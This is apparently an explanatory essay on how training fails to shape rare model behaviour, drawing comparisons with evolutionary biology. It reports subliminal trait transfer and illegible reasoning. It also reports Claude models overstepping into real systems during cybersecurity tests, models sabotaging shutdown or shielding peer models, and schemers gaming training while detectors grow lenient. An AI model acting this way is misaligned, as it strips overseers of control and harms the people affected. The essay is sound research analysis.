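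Transfer can also be useful. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), researchers rewarded traits such as truthfulness and removed all health-related data from the training set. The models still improved on tests about physical and mental health, so developers may be able to improve behavior in situations they never included in training.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

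In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a "student" model can pick up a trait from a "teacher" model by training on outputs that appear unrelated to that trait. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) summarizes one of their demonstrations, in which a student learned to classify handwritten digits well above chance without seeing any digit labels.

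Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed the usual procedure for language models. They told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal and asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else, fine-tuned a copy of the original model on 10,000 examples, and asked it about its favorite animal. In their strongest result with the model's standard instructions, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

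The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the model's parameters instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added ones. When they tested the same student without its standard instructions, only 12.9% of answers mentioned wolves. They therefore consider subliminal learning an unstable way for traits to pass between models.

The random seed used to generate the numbers also mattered much more than the seed used in training. Two students that learn from the same numbers may therefore end up with the same preference, even though no example rewards liking wolves. Comparing students trained with different seeds would not reveal this cause unless researchers also regenerated the data.

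Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) offer evidence in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that the effect is less of an artifact. They searched for the instruction that would best explain a set of numbers, and 18 of the 20 instructions they recovered named the right animal. The method worked even on some datasets that had not changed their students' preferences. The preferences appeared when they changed how those students were trained, for instance by fine-tuning only the table that represents each token. So the information was already in the data, and the details of training determined whether it affected the student.

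Hu and colleagues also took an existing collection of real preferred and rejected answers and selected subsets that made models more sycophantic or misaligned, although no answer stated the trait. Some of these effects carried over to different models. A company that filters out an unwanted word may therefore leave traces of the associated trait, although nobody has shown that this happened with goblins.

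A student can even acquire a trait that its teacher doesn't have. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tested sets of 30 colors, cities or animals. A teacher that preferred emerald, for example, could increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 678 of 900 tests, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own.

The teacher's trait still came first in about a quarter of tests, compared with one in 30 by chance. Most of the spillover also went to similar traits, much as OpenAI found tics about trolls and ogres alongside those about goblins. Similarly, in breeding, selecting for one trait often changes others that share some of its genes. In a model, the related traits may have no effect on the training loss.

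### Strange words in reasoning

Many recent models write a chain of thought before their final answer. Outcome-based training rewards only the answer, so the reward does not directly favor either of two wordings that lead to the same answer. This makes the wording of reasoning the best candidate for drift in released models.

OpenAI's o3 wrote strange phrases in its reasoning, such as "parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". The most systematic evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), which compares 14 models. Three of them, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then returned to coherent language in the final answer. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Reasoning also tended to be less legible on harder questions and in larger models trained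 by the same general method.

Cutting off the reasoning once it became illegible reduced accuracy by 53%, so the model seemed to need the strange text or something that followed it. But Jozdien, the work's author, acknowledged in a discussion of it that a model which always writes such text in training may do worse without it simply because the situation is unfamiliar.

*Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that much reasoning text is a leftover from training, like a vestigial organ. Its main example is a model trained to approve or reject loan applications. The model was rewarded for following a hidden rule, such as approving Canadians and rejecting Americans, and it learned to do so without necessarily mentioning nationality in its reasoning.

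After training, the model followed the rule in 99.5% of cases. When it had to answer without writing reasoning, it still did so in 73.6% of cases, or 81.3% if the instructions no longer asked for reasoning. If guessing would be right half the time, the model kept about half to two-thirds of its gain over guessing. The essay attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format, but losing the reasoning may explain part of it.

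The loan experiments also suggest how useless text could survive. Words that happen to accompany success can be reinforced along with it, as the coding model's full stops could be under GRPO. Mentioning income usually went with the right decision when the hidden rule was to approve applicants with a positive net income, and with the wrong decision when the rule was to approve those with a negative one. Across rules, training tended to make the model mention the relevant fact more often when doing so went with right decisions, and less often when it went with wrong ones. This is hitchhiking, because the words spread or disappear along with decisions that affect the reward.

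A commenter objected that a penalty for long reasoning would probably remove the useless parts. The essay's author agreed. A useless sentence doesn't reduce the model's reward unless there is a length penalty, in which case every extra word reduces it slightly. The penalty would have to be large enough to stand out from the noise, and it might also remove reasoning that helps people check the model.

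*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) lists six possible causes of strange text in chains of thought and ways to tell them apart. One is that the text is a spandrel, a biologist's term for a by-product of some other feature.

| Possible cause | What the strange text does | What researchers should find |
|---|---|---|
| New language | Expresses reasoning more efficiently | Removing it greatly reduces accuracy |
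| Spandrel | Nothing, but it once accompanied good reasoning | Removing it hardly matters |
| Fresh start | Helps the model leave an unproductive line of reasoning | It comes in long blocks, and removing it does some harm |
| Concealment | Hides reasoning from human readers | It is more common when people are likely to check |
| Natural drift | Nothing | Penalizing it costs no accuracy |
| Conflicting habits | Nothing, because two learned patterns interfere | It is more common on unusual questions |

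The available evidence gives little support to concealment as an explanation. 1a3orn reports that o3 used "marinade" 8,344 times as often as ordinary text does when solving science problems, but only 6,943 times as often on puzzles about alignment, where there was more reason to expect scrutiny. There is also some evidence against pure drift. When DeepSeek rewarded its R1 model for keeping its reasoning in one language, accuracy fell slightly. But adding any second reward can interfere with the first, so the small loss doesn't prove that mixing languages was useful.

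Meta's report on one of its coding models describes another way unrewarded habits can develop. Gibberish usually lowered the reward and declined early in training, but it could increase later if a few attempts containing it succeeded. The particular nonsense in those attempts would be random, and selection on the answers would spread it. Two runs might therefore reach the same accuracy with different strange words, as two bacterial populations might acquire different hitchhiking mutations.

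### Later training and human readers

Researchers disagree about which stage of training caused o3's strangest passages. Some who examined its reasoning from before safety training found that words had already changed their meaning, but that the long repetitions of words like "disclaim" and "illusions" were largely missing. They attribute most of the repetition to safety training. Others reply that even the earlier reasoning was much harder to read than that of most other models, and that o3 may not be typical of models trained with reinforcement learning.

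If the first group is right, the strange language in o3's reasoning has at least two causes. Shifts in meaning may have accumulated because the reward didn't depend on wording, while the repetitions were a side effect of training for another purpose. Counting strange words in the finished model's reasoning wouldn't separate these causes, so researchers would need to compare versions saved before and after each training stage.

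*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) notes that text can look like nonsense to people and still be useful to the model that wrote it. Its results suggest that the drift began when models were trained with reinforcement learning to solve new kinds of reasoning problems. If some of the illegible text helped the models reason, the reward would have selected it indirectly, because it led to better answers.

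*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that researchers define legibility inconsistently. Some ask people whether they can follow the reasoning, while others ask another model to judge. A text can be fluent but skip steps that only a strong model could fill in. Such reasoning might look normal in a count of odd words and still leave a human reader unable to check the answer.

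A different training method shows that reward can affect a model's wording. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a weaker model sometimes took over in the middle of a stronger model's reasoning. The reward depended on the final answer they reached together, so words that confused the weaker model could lower the reward. The stronger model's word choice stayed closer to the weaker model's than it did under ordinary GRPO.

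This is similar to biologists restoring selection on a trait that had been free to change. It supports the idea that ordinary training leaves some features of wording effectively unselected, but it doesn't show that noise determines them. The first successful attempts, human shorthand in the pretraining text, and later stages of training could all push the wording in a particular direction.

### A rare situation in cybersecurity tests

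In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic had never tested an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and lacked an intended solution within its limits.

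The models kept working on their assigned exercises, although they sometimes tried to stop. Anthropic found no sign that they were pursuing other goals or trying to avoid oversight. It did find that they tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real and were willing to risk harm to finish the task.

Training exercises usually reward persistence, because the next obstacle is normally part of the problem. A model that has learned to persist in thousands of ordinary tasks could easily persist in a situation it has never encountered. Noise alone would be unlikely to produce hours of competent work toward the assigned goal. The incidents therefore suggest that a model's behavior in a rare case can carry over from common ones, and can look purposeful even if training never selected it for the rare case.

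The biased reading of evidence is harder to explain. Anthropic searched the model's training for the origin and found no single cause. Examples appeared during reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as it continued, so the reward may not have directly favored them. More alignment training reduced the bias in a separate test, which shows that training could change the bias but not where it came from.

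Chance also affected the outcome. One of the models stopped its attack when it recognized that the systems were real, but when Anthropic restarted it from points in the record, it usually continued. This variation came from random sampling of a single trained model's output, so it can't show how much the tendency would vary between training runs. In a simulated version of another incident, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But the three models differed in much more than their random seeds.

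Behavior in rare situations can be less consistent. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* observes that models have little experience of acting for one person while negotiating with another. A Claude model running a vending machine might give a customer an absurdly generous discount or drive a very hard bargain. Ordinary tasks contain examples of both kindness to strangers and loyalty to an employer, and a model could carry over either one. In the cybersecurity tests, by contrast, most of what the models had learned about such exercises probably favored the same behavior.

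### Habits that nobody noticed

People investigated the goblins because they were funny and the cybersecurity incidents because they were serious. This makes striking causes look more common than they are. Suppose chance typically makes each of 10,000 words about 1.5 times as common or as rare from one model to the next. If these changes followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about 63 of the words would become at least 175% more common, as "goblin" did. The rise alone would therefore be weak evidence of a hidden reward. OpenAI's comparison of rewarded outputs is much better evidence because it tested a possible cause.

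The same bias affects what people conclude about drift. People are more likely to write up a habit with a traceable cause than one that drifted at random, because random drift leaves little to find. Nobody is likely to investigate why one coding model ends its comments with full stops and its successor doesn't. Even if someone did, a single training run couldn't show whether the habit would have turned out differently with another random seed.

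Searching more widely can reduce the problem. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other cases of similar or worse severity. Such a search helps estimate how rare a known kind of incident is, but it can't find habits nobody thought to look for. To estimate how many habits come from noise, researchers would have to choose a large sample of ordinary habits before looking at the results, then follow them through several complete training runs.

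## Predicting untrained behavior by treating a model as an agent

The cybersecurity incidents suggest that behavior can look purposeful even where training did not select it. It is less clear whether anyone could have forecast that behavior from the training objective. Philosophers of biology have long debated when such forecasts make sense for organisms, and much of their debate applies to models.

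### Unity of purpose

Biologists can say what a trait is for without mentioning agents, but Okasha argues that talk of goals adds something because a goal belongs to a whole organism. Saying that spines deter herbivores describes one trait of a cactus. Treating the cactus as an agent that tries to survive and reproduce implies that its spines, roots and flowers all contribute to the same end. If they do, a biologist who knows that end can predict traits that nobody has studied.

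Okasha calls this condition unity of purpose. Conflict inside the organism can break it. Some males of the fruit fly Drosophila pseudoobscura carry an X chromosome with genes that kill any sperm carrying a Y. These males produce far fewer sperm, which is bad for the fly but good for the chromosome. Another example is the liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself to the tip, where a sheep may swallow it. The fluke must enter a sheep to complete its life cycle. A biologist who asked how the climb helps the ant would find no answer, although the ant's foraging still helps it.

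Wilson objects that a strict reading of this condition would exclude nearly every organism, since conflicts between genes are common. Wilson suggests that unity comes in degrees, as it does in people, who can be inconsistent and still be agents. If so, predictions based on an organism's goal become gradually less reliable as conflict increases. According to Wilson, Okasha finds no theoretical guarantee that natural selection maximizes fitness, so the case for treating traits as adaptations has to rest on evidence.

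Trained models are probably less unified than most organisms, because each stage of training rewards something different. Pretraining favors accurate prediction of all kinds of text, including rude and dishonest text, while later stages may favor passing tests or pleasing users. The triggered behavior that Souly and colleagues planted resembles the ant's climb, since it serves someone other than the developer. Still, an observer who found the planted documents could predict the behavior from them.

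The fly's missing sperm benefit a chromosome and the ant's climb benefits a parasite, but a variant that spread by drift need not benefit anything. Looking for another agent with another goal would not help to predict such a variant.

### How the idea of an agent can mislead

In *Agential thinking*, Veit (2021) defines the practice as modeling something "as making a choice in order to achieve a goal". Veit mainly worries that it makes some hypotheses hard to think of. In one example, Pseudomonas fluorescens bacteria evolve a glue that lets them form a mat on the surface of their broth, where there is more oxygen. Mutants then appear that live in the mat without making glue. Biologists called them cheats because they multiply until the mat collapses.

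Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr proposed that the cheats might act as seeds for new mats, since these mutants can leave the mat. In a later experiment, groups whose life cycle included the cheats achieved higher fitness than groups that had to eliminate them. The label "cheats" suggests that a successful group should get rid of them, and Veit thinks the seeding explanation is simple enough that biologists might have found it sooner with a neutral word such as "non-producers".

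People also readily see things as agents. Veit cites a 1944 experiment in which adults watched two triangles and a circle move around a box and described the shapes as having intentions. This tendency is presumably stronger with a language model, which can write fluently about its own plans whether or not those plans affect what it does.

*The agent concept is a scientific tool* (Gardner, 2019) defends the practice by its results. A biologist has to name an agent and a goal to work out a trait's optimum, but doesn't have to believe that the trait has reached that optimum. The biologist uses the optimum to make a prediction that an experiment can test. Veit replies, in effect, that the method works where biologists have already identified what selection acts on and which pressures matter, and that it may then add little beyond a neat summary.

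The bacterial experiment shows how a test can correct a mistaken view. A developer deciding whether to release a model may have no such test of its behavior in a rare situation.

Drift limits the method even when a biologist has the right agent and goal. When S is small and mutation strongly favors the worse of two states, a biologist who predicts the better state will usually be wrong, although the trait matters little to overall fitness. A goal can therefore predict how well an organism does overall while being a poor guide to its individual traits. The optimum still shows which way a trait would probably move if selection became stronger.

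### The argument in steps

The case against predicting rare behavior from a training objective has three steps:

1. A prediction from the training objective is sound only if training selected the disposition for its effect on that objective.
2. Some dispositions receive too little signal for training to select them.
3. For those dispositions, a prediction from the training objective is therefore unsound.

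"Sound" here means well supported. An unsupported forecast can still come true. For example, guessing by coin flip whether the coding model waits or overwrites would be right about half the time.

Step 1 is too strict. A coding model that has closed files properly in thousands of programs will probably also do so in a programming language that appeared only twice in its training data. Two examples may be too few to select the habit in that language, but we can still predict it correctly from the objective, because a skill that training selected elsewhere also serves the objective there. Step 1 should therefore allow any disposition that comes from a selected mechanism, as long as the mechanism still serves the objective in the new situation. This condition is needed because a selected mechanism can fail to serve the objective in a new situation, as it did when the starlings gave up food for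 useless information.

Even with this change, the condition is necessary but not sufficient. Some small language models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, although doing so would have lowered their loss.

Step 2 has good support in reinforcement learning. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes a model's goals, gives an example. Many current models probably finish training without learning some kinds of reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the developer did not intend. The reward would favor this behavior, but the models never tried it in training, so they behave more like the pretrained model. A forecast based on the reward alone would overestimate how much they reward hack.

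However, we cannot identify the dispositions in step 2 by low frequency alone, because a few hundred planted documents were enough to train a triggered response. We can be fairly confident that some dispositions are effectively unselected, even though we cannot list them.

Step 3 follows with the change to step 1, but it removes only one basis for prediction. A developer could still predict a rare behavior from the pretraining text, related tasks or goals the model has acquired.

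### Three replies

One reply is that transfer from training on other tasks may shape rare behavior predictably. Emergent misalignment and the spread of goblins both followed recognizable patterns. A developer who knew which way transfer pushed a behavior could ignore the weak direct signal and still forecast the behavior well.

It is hard to predict which learned behavior a model will carry over to a new task. A model running a vending machine, for instance, could carry over either kindness to strangers or loyalty to an employer. Researchers can usually explain afterward which behavior carried over, but forecasting requires choosing one in advance. Even a successful forecast would not refute the argument, because the forecast is based on what the model learned in similar tasks, which may not be what would earn the most reward in the new one.

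Reasoning poses a more serious challenge. People eradicated smallpox even though eradicating a disease had never helped their ancestors reproduce. They had older desires, such as avoiding death and protecting others, and worked out how to satisfy them in new circumstances. A model that reasons about goals might likewise act purposefully in situations its training never covered. A forecaster would then need to know the model's goals, and whether training had selected for the particular act would matter little.

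Training may leave a model's goals underdetermined. Okasha discusses plankton that move up and down with the light each day. Light is the main cue, but the benefit probably comes from something that accompanies it, such as avoiding predators. Light and predation risk go together in the wild, so selection can produce a response to light without any response to predators, though an experimenter can separate the two with a lamp.

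The product p × Δ, which measures the signal for a behavior, can also measure the signal for a goal. Here p is the share of training episodes in which two goals call for different actions, and Δ is the resulting difference in reward. Suppose one coding model aims to pass tests and another aims to do what the user wants. If these aims lead to different actions in only one episode in 100,000, training hardly favors either goal, although it strongly favors the skills that both require. The drift barrier then applies to the goal, and a model could competently pursue whichever goal it has across a very wide range of situations.

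*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes a related point with three kinds of motivation:

- Fitness-seekers want reward, or want the influence over a model's later behavior that reward brings.
- Schemers want something else in the long run and perform well in training so that they keep their influence.
- Kludges are patchworks of narrower motives that together earn high reward in the training tasks.

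In the essay's simplified account of training, all three can be equally fit, so the essay turns to other considerations, which it calls implicit priors. One favors schemers, because many different long-term goals would lead to scheming. Another favors simpler motives, because a schemer has to do extra reasoning about why reward is useful. These priors play the role that mutation bias plays for a neutral trait, but nobody has measured them nearly as well. The essay also suggests that a schemer's original goal might fade if it never affected what the model did in training, leaving a model that simply seeks reward.

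A model's goals may also change after training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up, says that the original essay left out the effects of reflection and deliberation, which might be the main cause of AI motivations. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that motives can shift during use, for example through context that copies of a model share. If motives do shift, goals measured before release would support forecasts only for a while.

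The most practical reply is that developers can raise p by adding more examples of rare situations. This is often the best option and requires no theory about the model's goals.

Adding situations to training works only for those that somebody has thought of. If each situation made up a thousandth of the examples, a thousand unrelated situations would fill the whole training set, so developers have to rely on transfer to cover the rest. Extra reinforcement learning tasks may achieve nothing if the model never tries the better response. The added situations may also look artificial, and a model could learn to behave well only in situations that resemble them.

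### A shutdown notice in the middle of a task

Suppose the coding model is halfway through a task when it gets a message saying it will be shut down in one minute. The model might stop, ask for more time or disable the shutdown program. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) defines resistance broadly to include pleading, bargaining, delaying and trying to secure a backup. It grades each response on what the model tries to do about the shutdown, regardless of tone.

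Training rewarded finished tasks but not unfinished ones, so someone forecasting from selection would expect the model to delay the shutdown until the tests pass. If training included few or no shutdown notices, this forecast depends on whether a mechanism the model learned in other situations also produces behavior that would be rewarded here.

A prediction based on transfer depends on which ordinary behavior is closest. If the model has learned to work around error messages and broken tools, it may treat the notice as another obstacle. If it has learned to follow the most recent instruction, it will stop. It might also copy the way people in its pretraining text respond to threats.

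To predict a model's behavior by treating it as an agent, we need to know its goal. If the goal is to finish the work, we should expect the model to resist shutdown only when shutdown would prevent that. If the goal is to keep running, it should resist even after the work is finished. If the goal is to follow instructions, it should stop once it identifies which instruction takes priority.

All three approaches can predict resistance, so we can learn little about its cause from observing it once. We would learn more by changing one condition at a time.

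| Change | Training selected the response to shutdown notices | The response transferred from ordinary tasks | The model reasons from a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the reward for stopping in training tasks with shutdown notices | Behavior reverses | Little change if such tasks are rare | Little change if such tasks are rare |
| Reward the model for giving up on ordinary tasks when it meets an obstacle | Little change | Less resistance | Little change, unless this alters its goal |
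| Tell the model that another system will finish the work | Little change | Little change | Resistance ends if it wants the work finished, but continues if it wants to keep running |

The last row adapts a test that Okasha describes from research on animals. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive to it. If the rat keeps pressing, the psychologist Anthony Dickinson counts the behavior as a habit. If it stops, the pressing depended on whether it still wanted the food. Such tests are necessary because behavior that follows a simple rule can look planned. For example, Portia spiders appear to plan the long detours they take to reach their prey, but experiments show that they follow horizontal lines in their field of vision.

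*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* provides partial evidence from more than 100,000 trials across thirteen models. Several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. How often they did this depended on the model and the wording of the instructions. Models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. A model that reasoned carefully about whom to obey would probably do the opposite, so this result looks more like a habit of attending to the user's message.

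In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. When the researchers stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting. This is evidence against a strong general drive to keep running, at least in that setting. The result doesn't distinguish reasoning from transfer, because a model might comply after working out what the developer wanted or because it had learned to follow clear instructions.

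*ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts shutdown requests into other tasks, including recorded sessions with software developers. In those sessions, Qwen failed to comply 6.1% of the time, Kimi 1.8% and DeepSeek 1.7%, while four other models always complied. Models ignored 2.7% of direct requests to stop but only 0.3% of requests that said the task had been canceled. We would expect this difference if models pursue the task as a goal, because cancellation removes the reason to finish. But models also ignored only 0.4% of requests presented as a manager's intervention, which doesn't necessarily make the work less useful, so authority or wording may explain part of the difference.

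In the benchmark tasks that *ShutdownMod* also used, most models that failed to comply issued the next command for the task. This is consistent with a transferred habit of continuing a task, though a model that had decided to resist might do the same.

Unfinished work does not explain as easily why models protect each other in experiments. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind found scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of a goal. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz left out such language, but Gemini 3 Flash still disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model with which it had a good history. Fortune (2026) also reports one possible explanation, that models copy a human tendency to protect others. If so, training them on stories in which people accept the loss of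 a colleague should reduce the behavior, even if no story mentions AI.

### What evolution implies for alignment

A well-known argument in AI safety compares training to human evolution. Selection favored genes only for how well they spread, yet people use contraception and devote their lives to art. A model trained on one objective might similarly pursue something else once its circumstances or abilities change.

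Critics reply that fitness measures how strongly selection favors a trait, and that selection has no single target. Suppose a breeder lets every light moth reproduce but only half of the dark ones. Light moths then have twice the fitness of dark ones, but the breeder selected for color. In England, pollution favored dark moths, and cleaner air later favored light ones again. They add that most people still want children, along with the many other things selection led them to want. The critics expect a model trained consistently on one objective to keep to it at least as well.

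Defenders of the original argument answer that it requires only that selection produced some general desires, not a single target. Those desires can lead to entirely new actions when people gain new abilities. This seems a fair answer, and it resembles the reply from reasoning. But the critics' point about measurement matters for forecasting. If fitness only summarizes which traits did well in past conditions, it can't be used to make forecasts for conditions that never arose, and reward has the same limitation.

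Some writers prefer to compare training to selective breeding, because developers choose both the training tasks and the behavior they reward. Dogs make the comparison encouraging, since breeders wanted companions that rarely attack people and largely got them. But breeders can select only for behavior they see. A dog's reaction to its first house fire depends mostly on traits breeders chose for other reasons, so the comparison is more reassuring about everyday behavior than about emergencies.

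Clymer and colleagues examine the disputed hypothesis that a model will eventually become misaligned if developers keep correcting it with an imperfect measure. One argument for this is that there are far more ways to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned. It has the same form as the free fitness calculation, in which a trait produced by many genotypes can outweigh a slightly fitter one. The argument's strength depends on how weak selection is and on whether training can move between the two kinds of model without raising the loss. Clymer and colleagues know of no tests of these assumptions.

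They also built two toy models. The first is a population of 10,000 agents, each with its own chance of becoming misaligned at every step. A detector removes the misaligned agents it can detect. The share of aligned agents fell only logarithmically with the number of steps, because agents that changed quickly tended to be caught and replaced. When the starting population contained fewer slow-changing agents, misalignment built up much faster.

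The second toy model uses gradient descent, and the detector's score is part of the loss. Whenever the detector reports misalignment, the update makes the model more aligned but also makes the detector slightly more lenient. Small pushes toward misalignment can then accumulate undetected. This is a problem for developers who oversample rare situations, because each round of correction may make the detector less reliable. The effect could be weaker in practice if fooling the detector also damaged the model's other abilities.

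Clymer and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents. For example, R1-Zero's reasoning appears mostly benign, even though DeepSeek did not train it to be honest or harmless. Most misalignment they have seen resembles either a character from the pretraining text or behavior that reinforcement learning rewarded. They think the hypothesis might fit more capable models better.

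### Rare situations with high stakes

The harm a disposition causes can be enormously out of proportion to how strongly training selects for or against it. Harm depends on how often the relevant situation arises in use and how much damage follows, while selection depends on how often that situation arises in training and how much the disposition changes the reward.

Suppose a situation arises once in 10 million tasks. A training run with 10 million tasks would include it once on average, and would have a 37% chance of missing it. If customers then gave the model a billion tasks a year, it would meet the situation about 100 times. If it responded wrongly each time and did $1 million of damage, the harm would total $100 million a year. By comparison, a clumsy comment that wasted one cent of a programmer's time in every tenth task would do $1 million of harm a year.

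Training could easily prioritize these problems in the opposite order. If a clumsy comment lowers the reward by 0.001 and the wrong response in the rare situation loses the full reward of 1, the average signal is 0.0001 for the comment and 0.0000001 for the rare situation. The comment therefore gets a thousand times as much signal, even though it does a hundredth as much harm.

In biology, selection can favor a rarely needed response when lacking it harms the organism itself. If one animal in 1,000 meets a certain predator and dies unless it has the right response, that response has a selection coefficient of about 0.001. In a population with an effective size (Ne) of 10,000, this is ten times 1/Ne, so selection can favor the response even though most animals never need it. A coding model's mistakes, however, mainly harm other people. If the reward depends only on whether the tests pass,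 deleting a customer's only backup lowers the reward no more than an ordinary bug does, and doesn't lower it at all if the tests still pass.

A developer can add a large penalty for the damage, but the training method may cancel the effect of its size. In versions of GRPO that divide by the group's standard deviation, a group with only two possible rewards produces the same update whether they differ by 1 or by 100. In that case, more examples of the situation would help.

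A situation can also be much more common in use than in training. Attackers look for situations that a developer overlooked, and once they find one, they can repeat it thousands of times. The stakes may even change the behavior. As *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out, a model that sought long-term power would have reason to behave well in training to reach deployment, where it could gain more. Adding ordinary training examples would then give little information about what it would do when the stakes were high.
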